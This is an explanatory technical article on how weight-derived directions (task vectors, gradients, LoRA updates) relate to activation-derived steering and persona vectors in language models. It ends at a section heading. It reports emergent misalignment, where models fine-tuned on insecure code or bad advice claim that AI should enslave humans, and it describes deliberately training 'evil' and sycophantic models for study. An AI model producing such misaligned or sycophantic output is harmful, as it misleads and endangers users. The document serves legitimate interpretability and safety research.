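# Weight-derived and activation-derived directions for a behavior in language models: when they agree, when they part, and what each predicts

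## Two ways to find a direction for a behavior

A large language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its weights are the entries of large matrices, which are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes for a particular text, so they change with the text. Researchers can use either to find a direction for a behavior such as flattery, which is a list of numbers they can use to make the model flatter more or less. They can compare the activations behind flattering answers with those behind candid ones, or they can train a model to flatter and look at how its weights changed.

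Developers already use activation-derived directions to watch for and counteract changes that training makes to a model's weights. This practice is sound only to the extent that activation-derived and weight-derived directions agree.

### Residual stream, weights and gradients

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that many of the relevant experiments use, has 28 layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which in this model is 3,584 numbers long. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Each part ends in a writer matrix, whose output is added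 directly to the residual stream. In attention this is the output matrix, and in the MLP it is the down-projection. Any change that training makes inside a layer can affect the residual stream only through these matrices.

Training reduces a loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the token that comes next. The weight gradient is the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if the corresponding weight grew a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. The activation gradient is the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream at one layer and token, and it has 3,584 entries, like the stream. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) points out that training does not act on activations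 directly. It changes the weights, which changes the activations.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning updates all parameters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrices and trains only an addition to each chosen one, which is the product of two thin matrices. The width of the thin matrices is the rank. At rank 64, which Grant and colleagues use, the addition to one down-projection of Qwen2.5-7B has about 1.4 million trainable numbers, compared with 68 million in the matrix itself, but it can write into the residual stream along at most 64 independent directions.

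### The recipe in activations

The review *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces activation subtraction back to a 2023 method that used a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Later versions average over many pairs. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a standard procedure for character traits. Grant and colleagues apply it to the trait "evil" as follows.

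1. Write two sets of system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On one side stands "You are an evil assistant", followed by one of five more specific instructions. On the other stands "You are a helpful assistant."
2. Put the same questions to the model under both prompts and collect the answers.
3. Have a second model score every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. Keep a question only if the "evil" answer scores at least 50 and the other one below 50.
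4. Run the kept answers through the model, record the residual stream at every layer, and average over the tokens of the response.
5. Subtract the average for the ordinary answers from the average for the evil ones.

The result is one persona vector per layer. Averaging over only the response tokens excludes activations at the instruction tokens, although attention still carries some information from the instruction into the response.

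The procedure varies between papers in ways that matter for later comparisons. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20 questions per trait and contrasts each trait with its opposite, whereas Grant and colleagues contrast it with ordinary helpfulness. The resulting directions, such as "evil minus kind" and "evil minus normal", may differ. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extends the procedure to 240 traits, such as "speculative" and "acerbic", with 2,400 responses on each side of every contrast.

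One uses the vector by adding a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs, which changes h to h + αv. Any vector used this way is a steering vector, whether it comes from averages or from training.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a reason to use a plain difference of averages over more complex statistical methods. Suppose one fixed vector v is added to each "negative" activation h₋ to bring it as close as possible to its "positive" partner h₊. The expected squared error is E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖², and setting its derivative to zero gives v = E(h₊ − h₋), the mean difference. The paper also compares methods on seven behaviors in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and the mean difference performed best on all seven. For corrigibility (acceptance of correction by humans), it reached 90% accuracy, against 82% for a direction from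 a trained classifier and 68% for the principal component of the differences, the axis along which they vary most. The theorem covers only how well v moves the negative activations onto the positive ones, and doesn't address how the change affects later layers.

### The recipes in weights

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the simplest weight direction, the task vector, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. It is a model's fine-tuned weights minus its starting weights, τ = θ_ft − θ_pre. Adding λτ to the starting weights with λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the model away from what the fine-tuning taught. In their best-known test, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the task vector from the original model instead lowered the share to 0.8%. Perplexity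 on Wikipedia text, a measure of fluency where lower is better, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size left toxicity at 4.8%, so the reduction depended on the task vector's direction, not just its size.

One can also find a weight direction with less compute, without a finished training run, by computing the weight gradient once on data that show the behavior and reversing its sign. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025) relates this direction to the task vector. If gradient descent processes the whole data set at once, then one epoch, or pass through the data, is a single step, and the task vector after it is exactly τ = −η∇L(θ_pre), where η is the learning rate. After k epochs, τ is −η times the sum of k gradients, each taken at a different point in training, so it keeps the direction of the first gradient only as long as the later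 ones point in roughly the same direction. This mostly held in the paper's experiments, where the gradients of the first five epochs had a cosine above 0.8 with the first one (1 would mean identical directions). But these were image models, and the exact result does not cover Adam, the optimizer family used for most fine-tuning of language models.

Below, "task vector" always means a difference between weights, but Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, use it for an activation vector, and note that they "overload the term". They studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. For example, given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the model continues with "Yellow". They copied a middle layer's residual stream at the last arrow into a run without examples, and this alone preserved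 about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning.

### Why the two need a translation

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a persona vector has 3,584 entries at each layer, while a task vector from full fine-tuning has more than seven billion, so the angle between them is undefined. The more basic difference is that a persona vector is a fixed displacement of the residual stream, whereas a change ΔW in a writer matrix adds ΔW·a to the stream, a vector that depends on the input a. The same update may therefore move the stream a long way on medical questions and hardly at all on poetry.

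The comparison therefore requires a choice of inputs. We can run a set of texts through the model before and after the update and average the change in the residual stream. This average is the induced shift. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, compute a version of it using a derivative. They attach a strength s to a LoRA update, so that s = 0 is the original model and s = 1 is the fine-tuned one, and take the derivative of the residual stream with respect to s at zero. The derivative still depends on the input, so they average it over a data set. This average is the single vector that approximates the derivatives with the smallest squared error, by the same argument that favors the difference of means. It omits the parts of the update's effect that vary from input to input and any nonlinear change as s grows.

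Some of that loss is unavoidable. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that steering and fine-tuning can express different functions, and that training both together works better than training either alone. The reverse translation is also possible, because the weight gradient of a writer matrix is the outer product of the activation gradient and another factor. In either case, a claim that a weight direction and an activation direction agree applies only to a particular layer and to particular tokens in particular texts.

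### Geometric agreement, and how large a cosine chance produces

Once both directions are in the same space, the usual way to compare them is cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones, and it ignores length. Two directions agree geometrically if their cosine is well above the level expected by chance. In a space of thousands of dimensions, that level can be surprisingly low or high, depending on how chance is defined.

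In the simplest case, u is fixed and v is drawn at random, with every direction equally likely. If we rotate the axes so that u lies along the first one, the cosine is v's first coordinate. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so the average square is 1/d and the typical cosine is about 1/√d, or 0.017 at 3,584 dimensions. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives this argument in full. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved that such cosines are nearly normally distributed when d is large, so about one in twenty falls outside ±2/√d, which is ±0.033 here. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses this cut-off. In weight space the typical cosine is even smaller, about 0.00012 for two random changes to that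 68-million-entry down-projection.

These figures apply to a single comparison. Researchers often make thousands, across layers, traits and matrices, and report the best. Cai and colleagues showed that the largest cosine among all pairs of n random vectors in d dimensions grows roughly as √(4 ln n / d). A thousand vectors make almost half a million pairs, and at 3,584 dimensions the closest pair has a cosine of about 0.08, nearly five times the typical value. When one fixed vector is compared with a thousand random ones, the largest absolute cosine is usually about 0.057.

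The larger problem is that real activations do not spread evenly over all directions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that in a Llama model, each layer's contributions to the 4,096-dimensional residual stream cluster in about 500 to 800 dimensions. Cosines between neighboring layers' contributions on unrelated tokens had a standard deviation of 0.033, twice the 0.016 that the simple formula gives.

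For steering vectors the gap can be far wider. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, took a mean-difference vector against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the model Qwen3-14B and compared it with 320 random vectors of each of three kinds:

| Where the random vectors come from | Standard deviation of the cosine | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any direction in the residual stream | 0.014 | 0% |
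| The eight main axes of variation in the activations | 0.34 | 8% |
| The steering vector's own example pairs, with random signs | 0.58 | 25% |

The middle figure implies that the steering vector lies almost entirely within those eight axes, since a vector wholly inside an eight-dimensional space would show a spread of 1/√8, or 0.35. For the bottom row, Luo and colleagues reversed the difference within each pair of examples with probability 1/2, then averaged again. The reversals shrink the average, but the pair differences share a dominant axis, and the average still tends to lie along it, in either direction, however many pairs are used.

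Suppose a fine-tune shifts the residual stream in a direction that has a cosine of 0.3 with some persona vector. That cosine is 18 standard deviations from zero if directions are drawn uniformly from 3,584 dimensions, but less than one if they are drawn from a handful of main axes with a spread like the one in the table. A cosine must exceed 1/√d to be meaningful, but that isn't enough, since almost any fine-tuning may move activations along those main axes. A better baseline is the shift from a harmless fine-tune, or the persona vector of an unrelated trait.

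### Functional agreement

Two directions agree functionally if intervening with either one changes behavior in the same way, whatever their cosine. To first order, adding αv to the residual stream changes a behavior score by α times the dot product of v with the score's gradient, so only the component of v along that gradient matters. Two vectors can share this component and differ in everything else. Conversely, two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.9 each have a component of length 0.44 perpendicular to the other, and their effects diverge if the model is sensitive to that component.

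Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that it is normal for steering vectors to have similar effects while pointing in different directions. For each of five traits in two small models, they built one vector from mean differences and another from principal components. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the trait scores of the steered outputs differed little (Cohen's d, a standardized difference, stayed below 0.27, and values below 0.2 are commonly considered negligible). Their explanation is that many directions in the residual stream have no first-order effect on the output, so adding any of them to a steering vector does not change its effect to first order.

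The mathematics is right, but there is reason to doubt the most striking case, where the cosine is −0.54. Part of the second vector points opposite to the first. If the vectors have equal length, the perpendicular part of the second would have to move the score about one and a half times as much as the whole first vector does to produce the same effect. Two vectors that both barely moved the score would also give near-equal scores, so such scores are good evidence only where both vectors clearly change the trait.

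Luo and colleagues found a much tighter link. They scaled every vector until it disturbed the model's output on neutral text by the same amount, and then measured its effect on sycophancy. Among the random-sign vectors, cosine with the original and size of effect had a rank correlation of 0.94. Only four had a larger effect than the original, and all four had cosines above 0.80. Among vectors made from the same material, cosine similarity therefore predicts the effect well. But 5% of the wholly random directions also produced at least 55% of the original vector's effect, so two directions can change behavior in the same way simply because they disturb the model equally.

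Two directions with a cosine of zero can still affect each other. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) examined perpendicular directions that each control whether a model refuses a request, and found that intervening on one changed how strongly the network represented the other.

Forecasting is a separate test, which checks whether a number computed before an edit or a training run can be used to predict which behavior will follow, and how much of it. A quantity that is only correlated with a behavior can forecast it well even if changing that quantity has no effect, while a vector that steers reliably may still be useless for identifying which data set will cause unwanted behavior. Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors for both forecasting and steering, but success at one does not imply success at the other.

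### Emergent misalignment

The most studied test case is emergent misalignment, broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they also misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming, for instance by claiming that AI should enslave humans. Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary of that paper, reports that about 20% of the answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions were misaligned, against 0% for the original GPT-4o. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from bad advice on health, law or car maintenance, and from reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. They also found an activation direction,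 which they labeled a "toxic persona", that produced misalignment in the original GPT-4o and suppressed it in the fine-tuned versions. Emergent misalignment is therefore well suited to comparing the two kinds of direction, since a change in weights creates it and a vector in activations can control it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, use a stricter definition, in which both the prompt and the harmful content must lie outside the training domain and the change must not be a mere loss of ability. They compared 8 models and 13 data sets and found that fine-tunes with nearly the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in different ways, some through deception and others through dangerous advice. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. Some attribute it to a latent persona that fine-tuning strengthens, others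 to the intent that the data imply, and others to the training process itself.

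## How a weight update becomes a shift in activations

A few lines of algebra give the exact change in a writer matrix's output after one gradient step on that matrix. They also show why a weight update usually isn't a steering vector, and when it is close to one.

### One gradient step on one matrix

At one token of one training example, a writer matrix W receives an input vector a and adds the output y = Wa to the residual stream. The error signal δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Because y is added directly to the stream, δ is also the activation gradient of the stream just after that addition.

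If we raise a single weight W_ij slightly, the output entry y_i rises by that amount times a_j, and the other entries of y stay the same. The loss therefore changes at the rate δ_i a_j. These rates, for all i and j, make up the weight gradient:

∇_W L = δaᵀ

For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix is the outer product of the error signal δ and the input a, so its entry in row i and column j is δ_i a_j. For a batch of text, the gradient is the sum of these products over all tokens, the form given in *The Reference Matters* (2026).

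A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by ΔW = −ηδaᵀ. When the matrix later receives a new input x, its output shifts by

ΔW x = −ηδ(a·x)

The error signal alone determines the direction of the shift, so activations move along the same line for every input. The dot product a·x determines the size and sign of the shift, and it is large when x resembles the training input.

Suppose a = (1, 2), δ = (−0.5, 0.1) and η = 0.1. The loss falls if the first output entry rises and the second drops a little. The step adds a matrix with the rows (0.05, 0.1) and (−0.01, −0.02) to W, with the following effect on four new inputs:

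| New input x | a·x | Shift from the weight step | Shift from the steering vector (0.2, −0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4 | (0.2, −0.04) | (0.2, −0.04) |
| (2, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0.2, −0.04) |
| (4, 2) | 8 | (0.4, −0.08) | (0.2, −0.04) |
| (−2, −1) | −4 | (−0.2, 0.04) | (0.2, −0.04) |

The steering vector moves all four inputs equally, but the weight step doesn't move (2, −1) and moves (−2, −1) in the opposite direction. A weight step therefore resembles steering only if −δ points along the steering vector and a·x is about the same for all the inputs we care about.

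### When many steps add up to a nearly constant vector

Fine-tuning takes many such steps, on many tokens. If the weights move so little that each token's error signal and input stay close to what the original weights would give, the steps add up, and the layer's output for a new input x shifts by −η Σ δ_i(a_i·x). This is a sum of the error signals, each weighted by how well its training token's input matches x.

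*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) supports this assumption with a toy network of three linear layers and a single output number. One training step changes that output by terms proportional to the error (here the derivative of the loss with respect to the output), plus a remainder proportional to the error squared. The error is large for most of pretraining, but in fine-tuning it is small if the model already handles the task fairly well, which makes the remainder negligible. The argument is weaker for training a polite model to give evil answers, because the model at first gives such answers a very low probability, so the error starts large.

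The last layer of this toy network is frozen, so the loss depends on the middle layer only through one fixed combination of its outputs. Every error signal at the middle layer is therefore a multiple of the same vector, whatever the training data. A language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens, so its error signals can point in many directions. They align only if the training data favor the same change across tokens.

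An exact identity separates what the training tokens share from what varies between them. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, use it for a different purpose, to train models with four-bit numbers. Let δ̄ and ā be the averages over n training tokens. Then

Σ δ_i a_iᵀ = n δ̄āᵀ + Σ (δ_i − δ̄)(a_i − ā)ᵀ

The products of an average with a deviation drop out because deviations from an average sum to zero. For a new input x, the term with the averages adds the shift −ηn(ā·x)δ̄, which always lies along δ̄. The whole update acts almost like a single steering vector if the error signals have a clear average direction, ā·x varies little between inputs, and the term with the deviations stays small.

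When all inputs share a large component, ā·x varies little between them. If every input in the example above had a third entry equal to 10, a·x would be 104 for (2, 1, 10) and 100 for (2, −1, 10), and the shifts would be (5.2, −1.04) and (5, −1). The second input's activation, which didn't shift before, would now shift 96% as far as the first's.

Real activations do have such a component. Cao and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model from scratch and found that almost every token's activation entering the MLP of a late layer had a positive cosine with the average activation. The average had a cosine of about 0.99 with the activations' leading singular direction. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 between randomly chosen activations, at one selected layer per model. If we scale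 all activations to length 1, an average cosine of 0.86 means that their common component has a length of √0.86, or about 0.93. These results are only indirect evidence for our purpose because they don't describe the inputs to writer matrices.

Cao and colleagues found that error signals, the gradients at the outputs of weight matrices, share a common direction less strongly than activations do. They measured this in ordinary pretraining, where the text covers a wide range of subjects and there is little reason to expect the errors to point in the same direction.

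Narrow fine-tuning can shift a model's activations even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied models fine-tuned on a single subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. When they added this average to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model answered unrelated prompts with text resembling the fine-tuning data. They suggest that because all the fine-tuning texts share a subject, the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time.

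To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned activations along the average shift with the original model's component. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning texts in all three models they tried, which means the shift had been helping there. On ordinary text, the loss fell in two of the three models, so the shift had been doing harm. In the third, a small Gemma model, replacing almost any component was disruptive. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the shift, and even one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts made a clear difference. The algebra suggests this happens because a constant shift raises the loss on ordinary text, so the error signals from that text oppose it.

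But for many fine-tunes, a constant vector loses much of the effect. If we replace ΔWx with its average over inputs, ΔWx̄, we make an error of ΔW(x − x̄) on each input, and these errors grow with the spread of the inputs. Kunda and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for the derivative of a whole layer's output. They also measured the loss in practice, using LoRA adapters for three answer styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language). They converted each adapter into one vector per layer and used a classifier to check how often the answers had the intended style.

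In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the vectors reached 76.4%, against 89.4% for the weight edits. They reached 32.6% against 76.7% in Mistral-7B, and 33.7% against 68.5% in a small Gemma model. On analogies, the vectors reached 69.8% in Qwen but almost never worked in Mistral and Gemma (0.3% each, against 77.5% and 62.3% with the weight edits). A fixed vector may fail there because an analogy has to fit the question, but that would not explain the Qwen result. The vectors did better on bullet points, with 64.1% in Mistral and 55.9% in Gemma. Part of that is probably default formatting, since even the weakest steering method in the comparison scored about a third. The gaps between vectors and weight edits also include the error from extrapolating the derivative at strength zero.

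### Where the translation is exact

Some edits can be made identically in activations or in weights. The simplest is adding a constant vector to a layer's output, which is the same as changing its bias, the fixed vector b that some layers add to a matrix's output to give Wa + b. Steering by αv gives Wa + (b + αv). *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to build a common framework for steering and weight edits. The identity holds only if we steer at every token, but many people steer only the response. The writer matrices of Qwen2.5 also have no bias, so the edit requires adding one. Without a bias, the edit ΔW = vāᵀ/‖ā‖², where ā is the mean input, can approximate adding v. For an input a, it shifts the output by v(ā·a)/‖ā‖², which is nearly v when the inputs share a large common component.

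Removing a direction from a writer matrix's output is also equivalent to editing the matrix. Let r be a unit vector. To remove r from the output y = Wa, we subtract the component of y along r, which leaves y − r(r·y) = (I − rrᵀ)y = (I − rrᵀ)Wa, where I is the identity matrix. The edited matrix W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W produces this result directly, so its output has no component along r for any input. If r is the first coordinate axis, for example, the edit sets the first row of W to zero.

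Applying this edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, any biases and the token embeddings (the vectors from which the stream starts) keeps the stream from having any component along r. Editing one matrix does less than removing r from the stream at that layer, because what earlier layers wrote along r remains. No steering vector can reproduce the edit, because the amount to subtract, r·y, varies with the input.

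A difference of means also appears exactly in one kind of training. A logistic-regression classifier estimates the probability that an activation h comes from a text showing the behavior as σ(w·h), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Im and Li start it from w = 0. Every prediction is then 1/2, so each positive example has an error of −1/2 and each negative example an error of +1/2. With equally many examples of both kinds, one gradient step gives

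w = (η/4)(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two average activations. This is exactly the direction that one would use for steering.

The direction of the step depends strongly on the balance between the classes. With 60% positive examples, the step points along 0.6μ₊ − 0.4μ₋, which equals half the difference of means plus a fifth of the midpoint between them. The midpoint may well be ten times as long as the difference when activations share a large common component. In that case, the midpoint term is four times as long as the difference term, which is the part we want.

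After the first step, the errors are no longer equal. They shrink for examples the classifier already gets right, so the difficult examples come to dominate the sum. Im and Li warn that later steps may deviate significantly from the mean difference. In their corrigibility data, the classifier's direction was still similar to the mean difference after 1,000 steps, and they attribute its weaker steering to the vector's short length.

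This result concerns the input side of the outer product. The classifier has only one output, so δ is a single number and the mean difference comes from the inputs a. When training changes a writer matrix, the direction of the resulting shift in the residual stream comes from δ. Im and Li's proof does not imply that δ lies along the mean difference.

### A gated MLP, to first order

Actual fine-tuning usually changes several matrices in a layer at once, which also changes the inputs that the writer matrices receive. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Dyah Adila, John Cooper and colleagues work out the combined effect for the gated MLP, the type that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use. It has three matrices. The gate matrix W_g and the up matrix W_u both multiply the MLP's input h. A nonlinear function φ acts on the gate's result, and the MLP multiplies the two results entry by entry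 (written ⊙):

m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h

The down-projection W_d, which is the writer matrix, then turns m into the output W_d m.

Suppose we steer the MLP's input by a small vector Δh. By the product rule, the output changes by about

W_d[φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

If we instead make small changes to the three matrices, the output changes by about

W_d[φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)] + ΔW_d m

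The brackets have the same form in both formulas, with ΔW_g h in place of W_g Δh and ΔW_u h in place of W_u Δh. Only the last term, ΔW_d m, has no counterpart; it is the shift from the one-matrix derivation, with m as the input. Both formulas leave out terms that grow with the square of the change, so they hold only for small changes.

Despite the shared form, one Δh generally cannot reproduce both changes inside the bracket, because in Qwen2.5-7B its 3,584 components would have to satisfy 37,888 equations. Steering the input can at best match the MLP's total output, and the Δh needed to do so generally differs between inputs.

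Steering after the MLP avoids the difficulty, because a vector added to the output can include ΔW_d m directly. Adila and colleagues recommend steering after the whole layer, which they call the block, because fine-tuning also changes attention, whose contribution reaches the stream without passing through the MLP. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, they found that the MLP's output is only 40–70% as large as the layer's output. They take this ratio as the share of fine-tuning's effect that steering after the MLP can reproduce. But the ratio compares total outputs, not the changes that fine-tuning makes to them, so it doesn't measure that share.

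Adding a fixed vector v to the MLP's output gives the same sum as adding it to the layer's output. The choice of location matters for activation adapters, which are small trained functions that compute the shift from the activation. An adapter on the MLP's output receives only that output, while an adapter after the whole layer receives the entire residual stream, including what attention and all earlier layers have added. In the extreme case where W_d = 0, the MLP's output is zero for every input, so an adapter there could only add a fixed vector.

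An adapter that receives the whole stream has a small disadvantage, because it no longer receives the MLP's output separately. Adila and colleagues prove that the best linear adapter after the layer imitates one placed after the MLP with a relative squared error equal to a weighted average of sin²θ, where the angles θ measure how differently the desired shifts and the stream vary across examples. If all the angles were 30°, this error would be 0.25.

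*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* reports tests of rank-8 adapters placed after every layer, in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and on six reasoning benchmarks. Average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, with at most 0.04% as many trainable parameters. (The paper's conference abstract gives a range of 0.4 to 1.5 points.) Training only one constant vector per layer came within 1.7 to 4.7 points on average, although it lost 11.8 points in Qwen3-4B on ListOps, a test with long nested expressions.

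Constant shifts can therefore achieve much of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on such benchmarks. It is less clear how much of the improvement from fine-tuning they capture, because the comparison doesn't include the models' scores before fine-tuning. On Winogrande, where guessing yields 50%, full fine-tuning reached only 51.4% and 58.2% in the two smallest models.

### Functions that only one of them can express

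Steering and fine-tuning can compute different things even when their accuracy is similar. Adila and colleagues show the difference with a simplified layer, x + WF(x), where F is a fixed nonlinear function. Fine-tuning W changes WF(x), the term the layer adds to x, but doesn't change x. A linear activation adapter after the layer acts on the whole sum, so it must apply the same transformation to x and WF(x).

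Their example is one-dimensional, with W = 1 and F(x) = ReLU(x), which equals x for positive x and zero otherwise. Fine-tuning can produce x + αF(x), and steering with a linear adapter can produce β(x + F(x)). Neither can compute the absolute value |x|. At x = −1 the fine-tuned layer outputs −1 whatever α is, since F(−1) = 0. The steered layer outputs 2β at x = 1 and −β at x = −1, and no β makes both equal to 1. A constant steering vector is even more limited, because it adds the same amount to both outputs and leaves them 3 apart. Together, fine-tuning and the linear adapter can produce any combination of x and F(x), including −x + 2F(x), which is |x|.

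The restriction applies to a single layer with fixed F. In a full model, fine-tuning also changes the matrices inside F, and other layers can make up for what one layer lacks.

### Training both at once

Training the two kinds of update together seems natural if they can do different things. When Adila and colleagues did this with a LoRA update and an activation adapter, they found that the two at first learn the same subspace, meaning that they write into the residual stream along the same few directions.

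The outer product explains why. In the simplified layer, with squared error as the loss, the adapter's early updates are proportional to RYᵀ and the weight updates to RFᵀ. Here R contains the errors on all examples, Y the layer's outputs and F the features. Both are sums of outer products with the same errors on the output side. The directions need not coincide, since Y and F weight the errors differently. But in three layers of a Llama model on Winogrande, the 50 leading directions of the two updates matched almost one to one. (The text describes these as output-side directions, as the argument requires, while the figure's caption calls them input-side.)

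They also compared the shifts on 100 prompts. The change that LoRA caused in the MLP's output correlated strongly with the shift from the activation adapter. The weight-derived and activation-derived directions agree geometrically here because both updates follow the same error signals. We can't infer from this result whether a persona vector, which involves no loss, would agree with either.

Adila and colleagues removed LoRA's output directions from the adapter's output matrix during training so that the two updates would learn different things. This is the matrix edit described above, applied to several directions at once, and it brought the cosine between the shifts close to zero. The accuracies below are in percent, and both joint versions combine rank-8 LoRA with an activation adapter.

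| Model | Benchmark | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 16 | Activation adapter | Joint | Joint, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 32.2 | 31.8 | 31.2 | 31.3 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | BoolQ | 88.2 | 84.7 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Winogrande | 58.2 | 57.0 | 64.3 | 52.4 | 56.9 | 59.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | GSM8K | 23.4 | 22.6 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 22.8 | 24.4 |
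| Gemma-3-1B | BoolQ | 83.3 | 84.7 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Winogrande | 51.4 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 50.8 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 37.0 | 37.6 | 38.3 | 37.3 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | BoolQ | 91.4 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Winogrande | 83.0 | 84.6 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 82.7 | 83.5 |

The constraint helps somewhat, as the orthogonal version beats unconstrained joint training in seven of the nine rows and by 0.7 points on average. The case for training in both spaces at all is weaker. Adila and colleagues report gains of up to 3.8 points, which matches the BoolQ result for Llama, where the orthogonal version scored 88.5% and rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7%. But rank-16 LoRA scored 88.4% without any activation adapter.

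Rank-16 LoRA is also the fairer comparison because its trainable parameter count is 0.9% of the model's, close to the joint versions' 0.79%. The orthogonal version beats it in five rows, ties in one and loses in three. All five wins are by 0.6 points or less, about as much as accuracy varied between training runs, while the largest loss is 5 points. On these benchmarks, joint training's ability to express more functions made little measurable difference.

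## Does the first training gradient point along the activation direction?

The algebra of a weight update does not guarantee that its error signals lie along a persona vector. We can check whether they do before training, because one forward and one backward pass through the original model give the gradient on the training texts.

Grant and colleagues checked this for ten model-trait pairs. At each token of a training response, they computed the cosine between the persona vector and the negative activation gradient, which is the direction that lowers the loss fastest. They averaged the cosines over all response tokens in 200 texts. A positive average means that, on the whole, moving the activations toward the trait would lower the loss.

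For "evil" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they used texts in which the assistant gives malicious advice and took the gradient after the 20th of the model's 28 layers. The average cosine was 0.0122, whereas a random vector of the same length gave a value near zero. The other settings gave values of the same order:

| Model | Trait in the training data | Average cosine with the trait's persona vector |
|---|---|---|
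| Qwen2.5-7B | Pirate speech | 0.0233 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Evil | 0.0122 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination (invented facts) | 0.0090 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Optimism | 0.0062 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All capitals | 0.0055 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Spanish | 0.0011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | −0.0013 |
| Qwen3-4B | Evil | 0.0186 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Evil | 0.0112 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Evil | 0.0034 |

Nine of the ten values are positive. If each sign were a coin toss, nine or more would be positive about 1% of the time, but the ten are not independent because seven share a model and four share the evil data. The exception is sycophancy, yet fine-tuning on sycophantic answers still raised Qwen2.5-7B's sycophancy score from about 2 to 94 out of 100.

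For the Qwen3-4B value, Grant and colleagues computed the activation direction differently. The model refused to play an evil assistant in all 1,000 attempts, so the usual method gave a direction that separated refusals from ordinary answers. They instead ran evil answers written by Qwen2.5-14B through Qwen3-4B and averaged its activations on those.

### Why an average of 0.012 can be real

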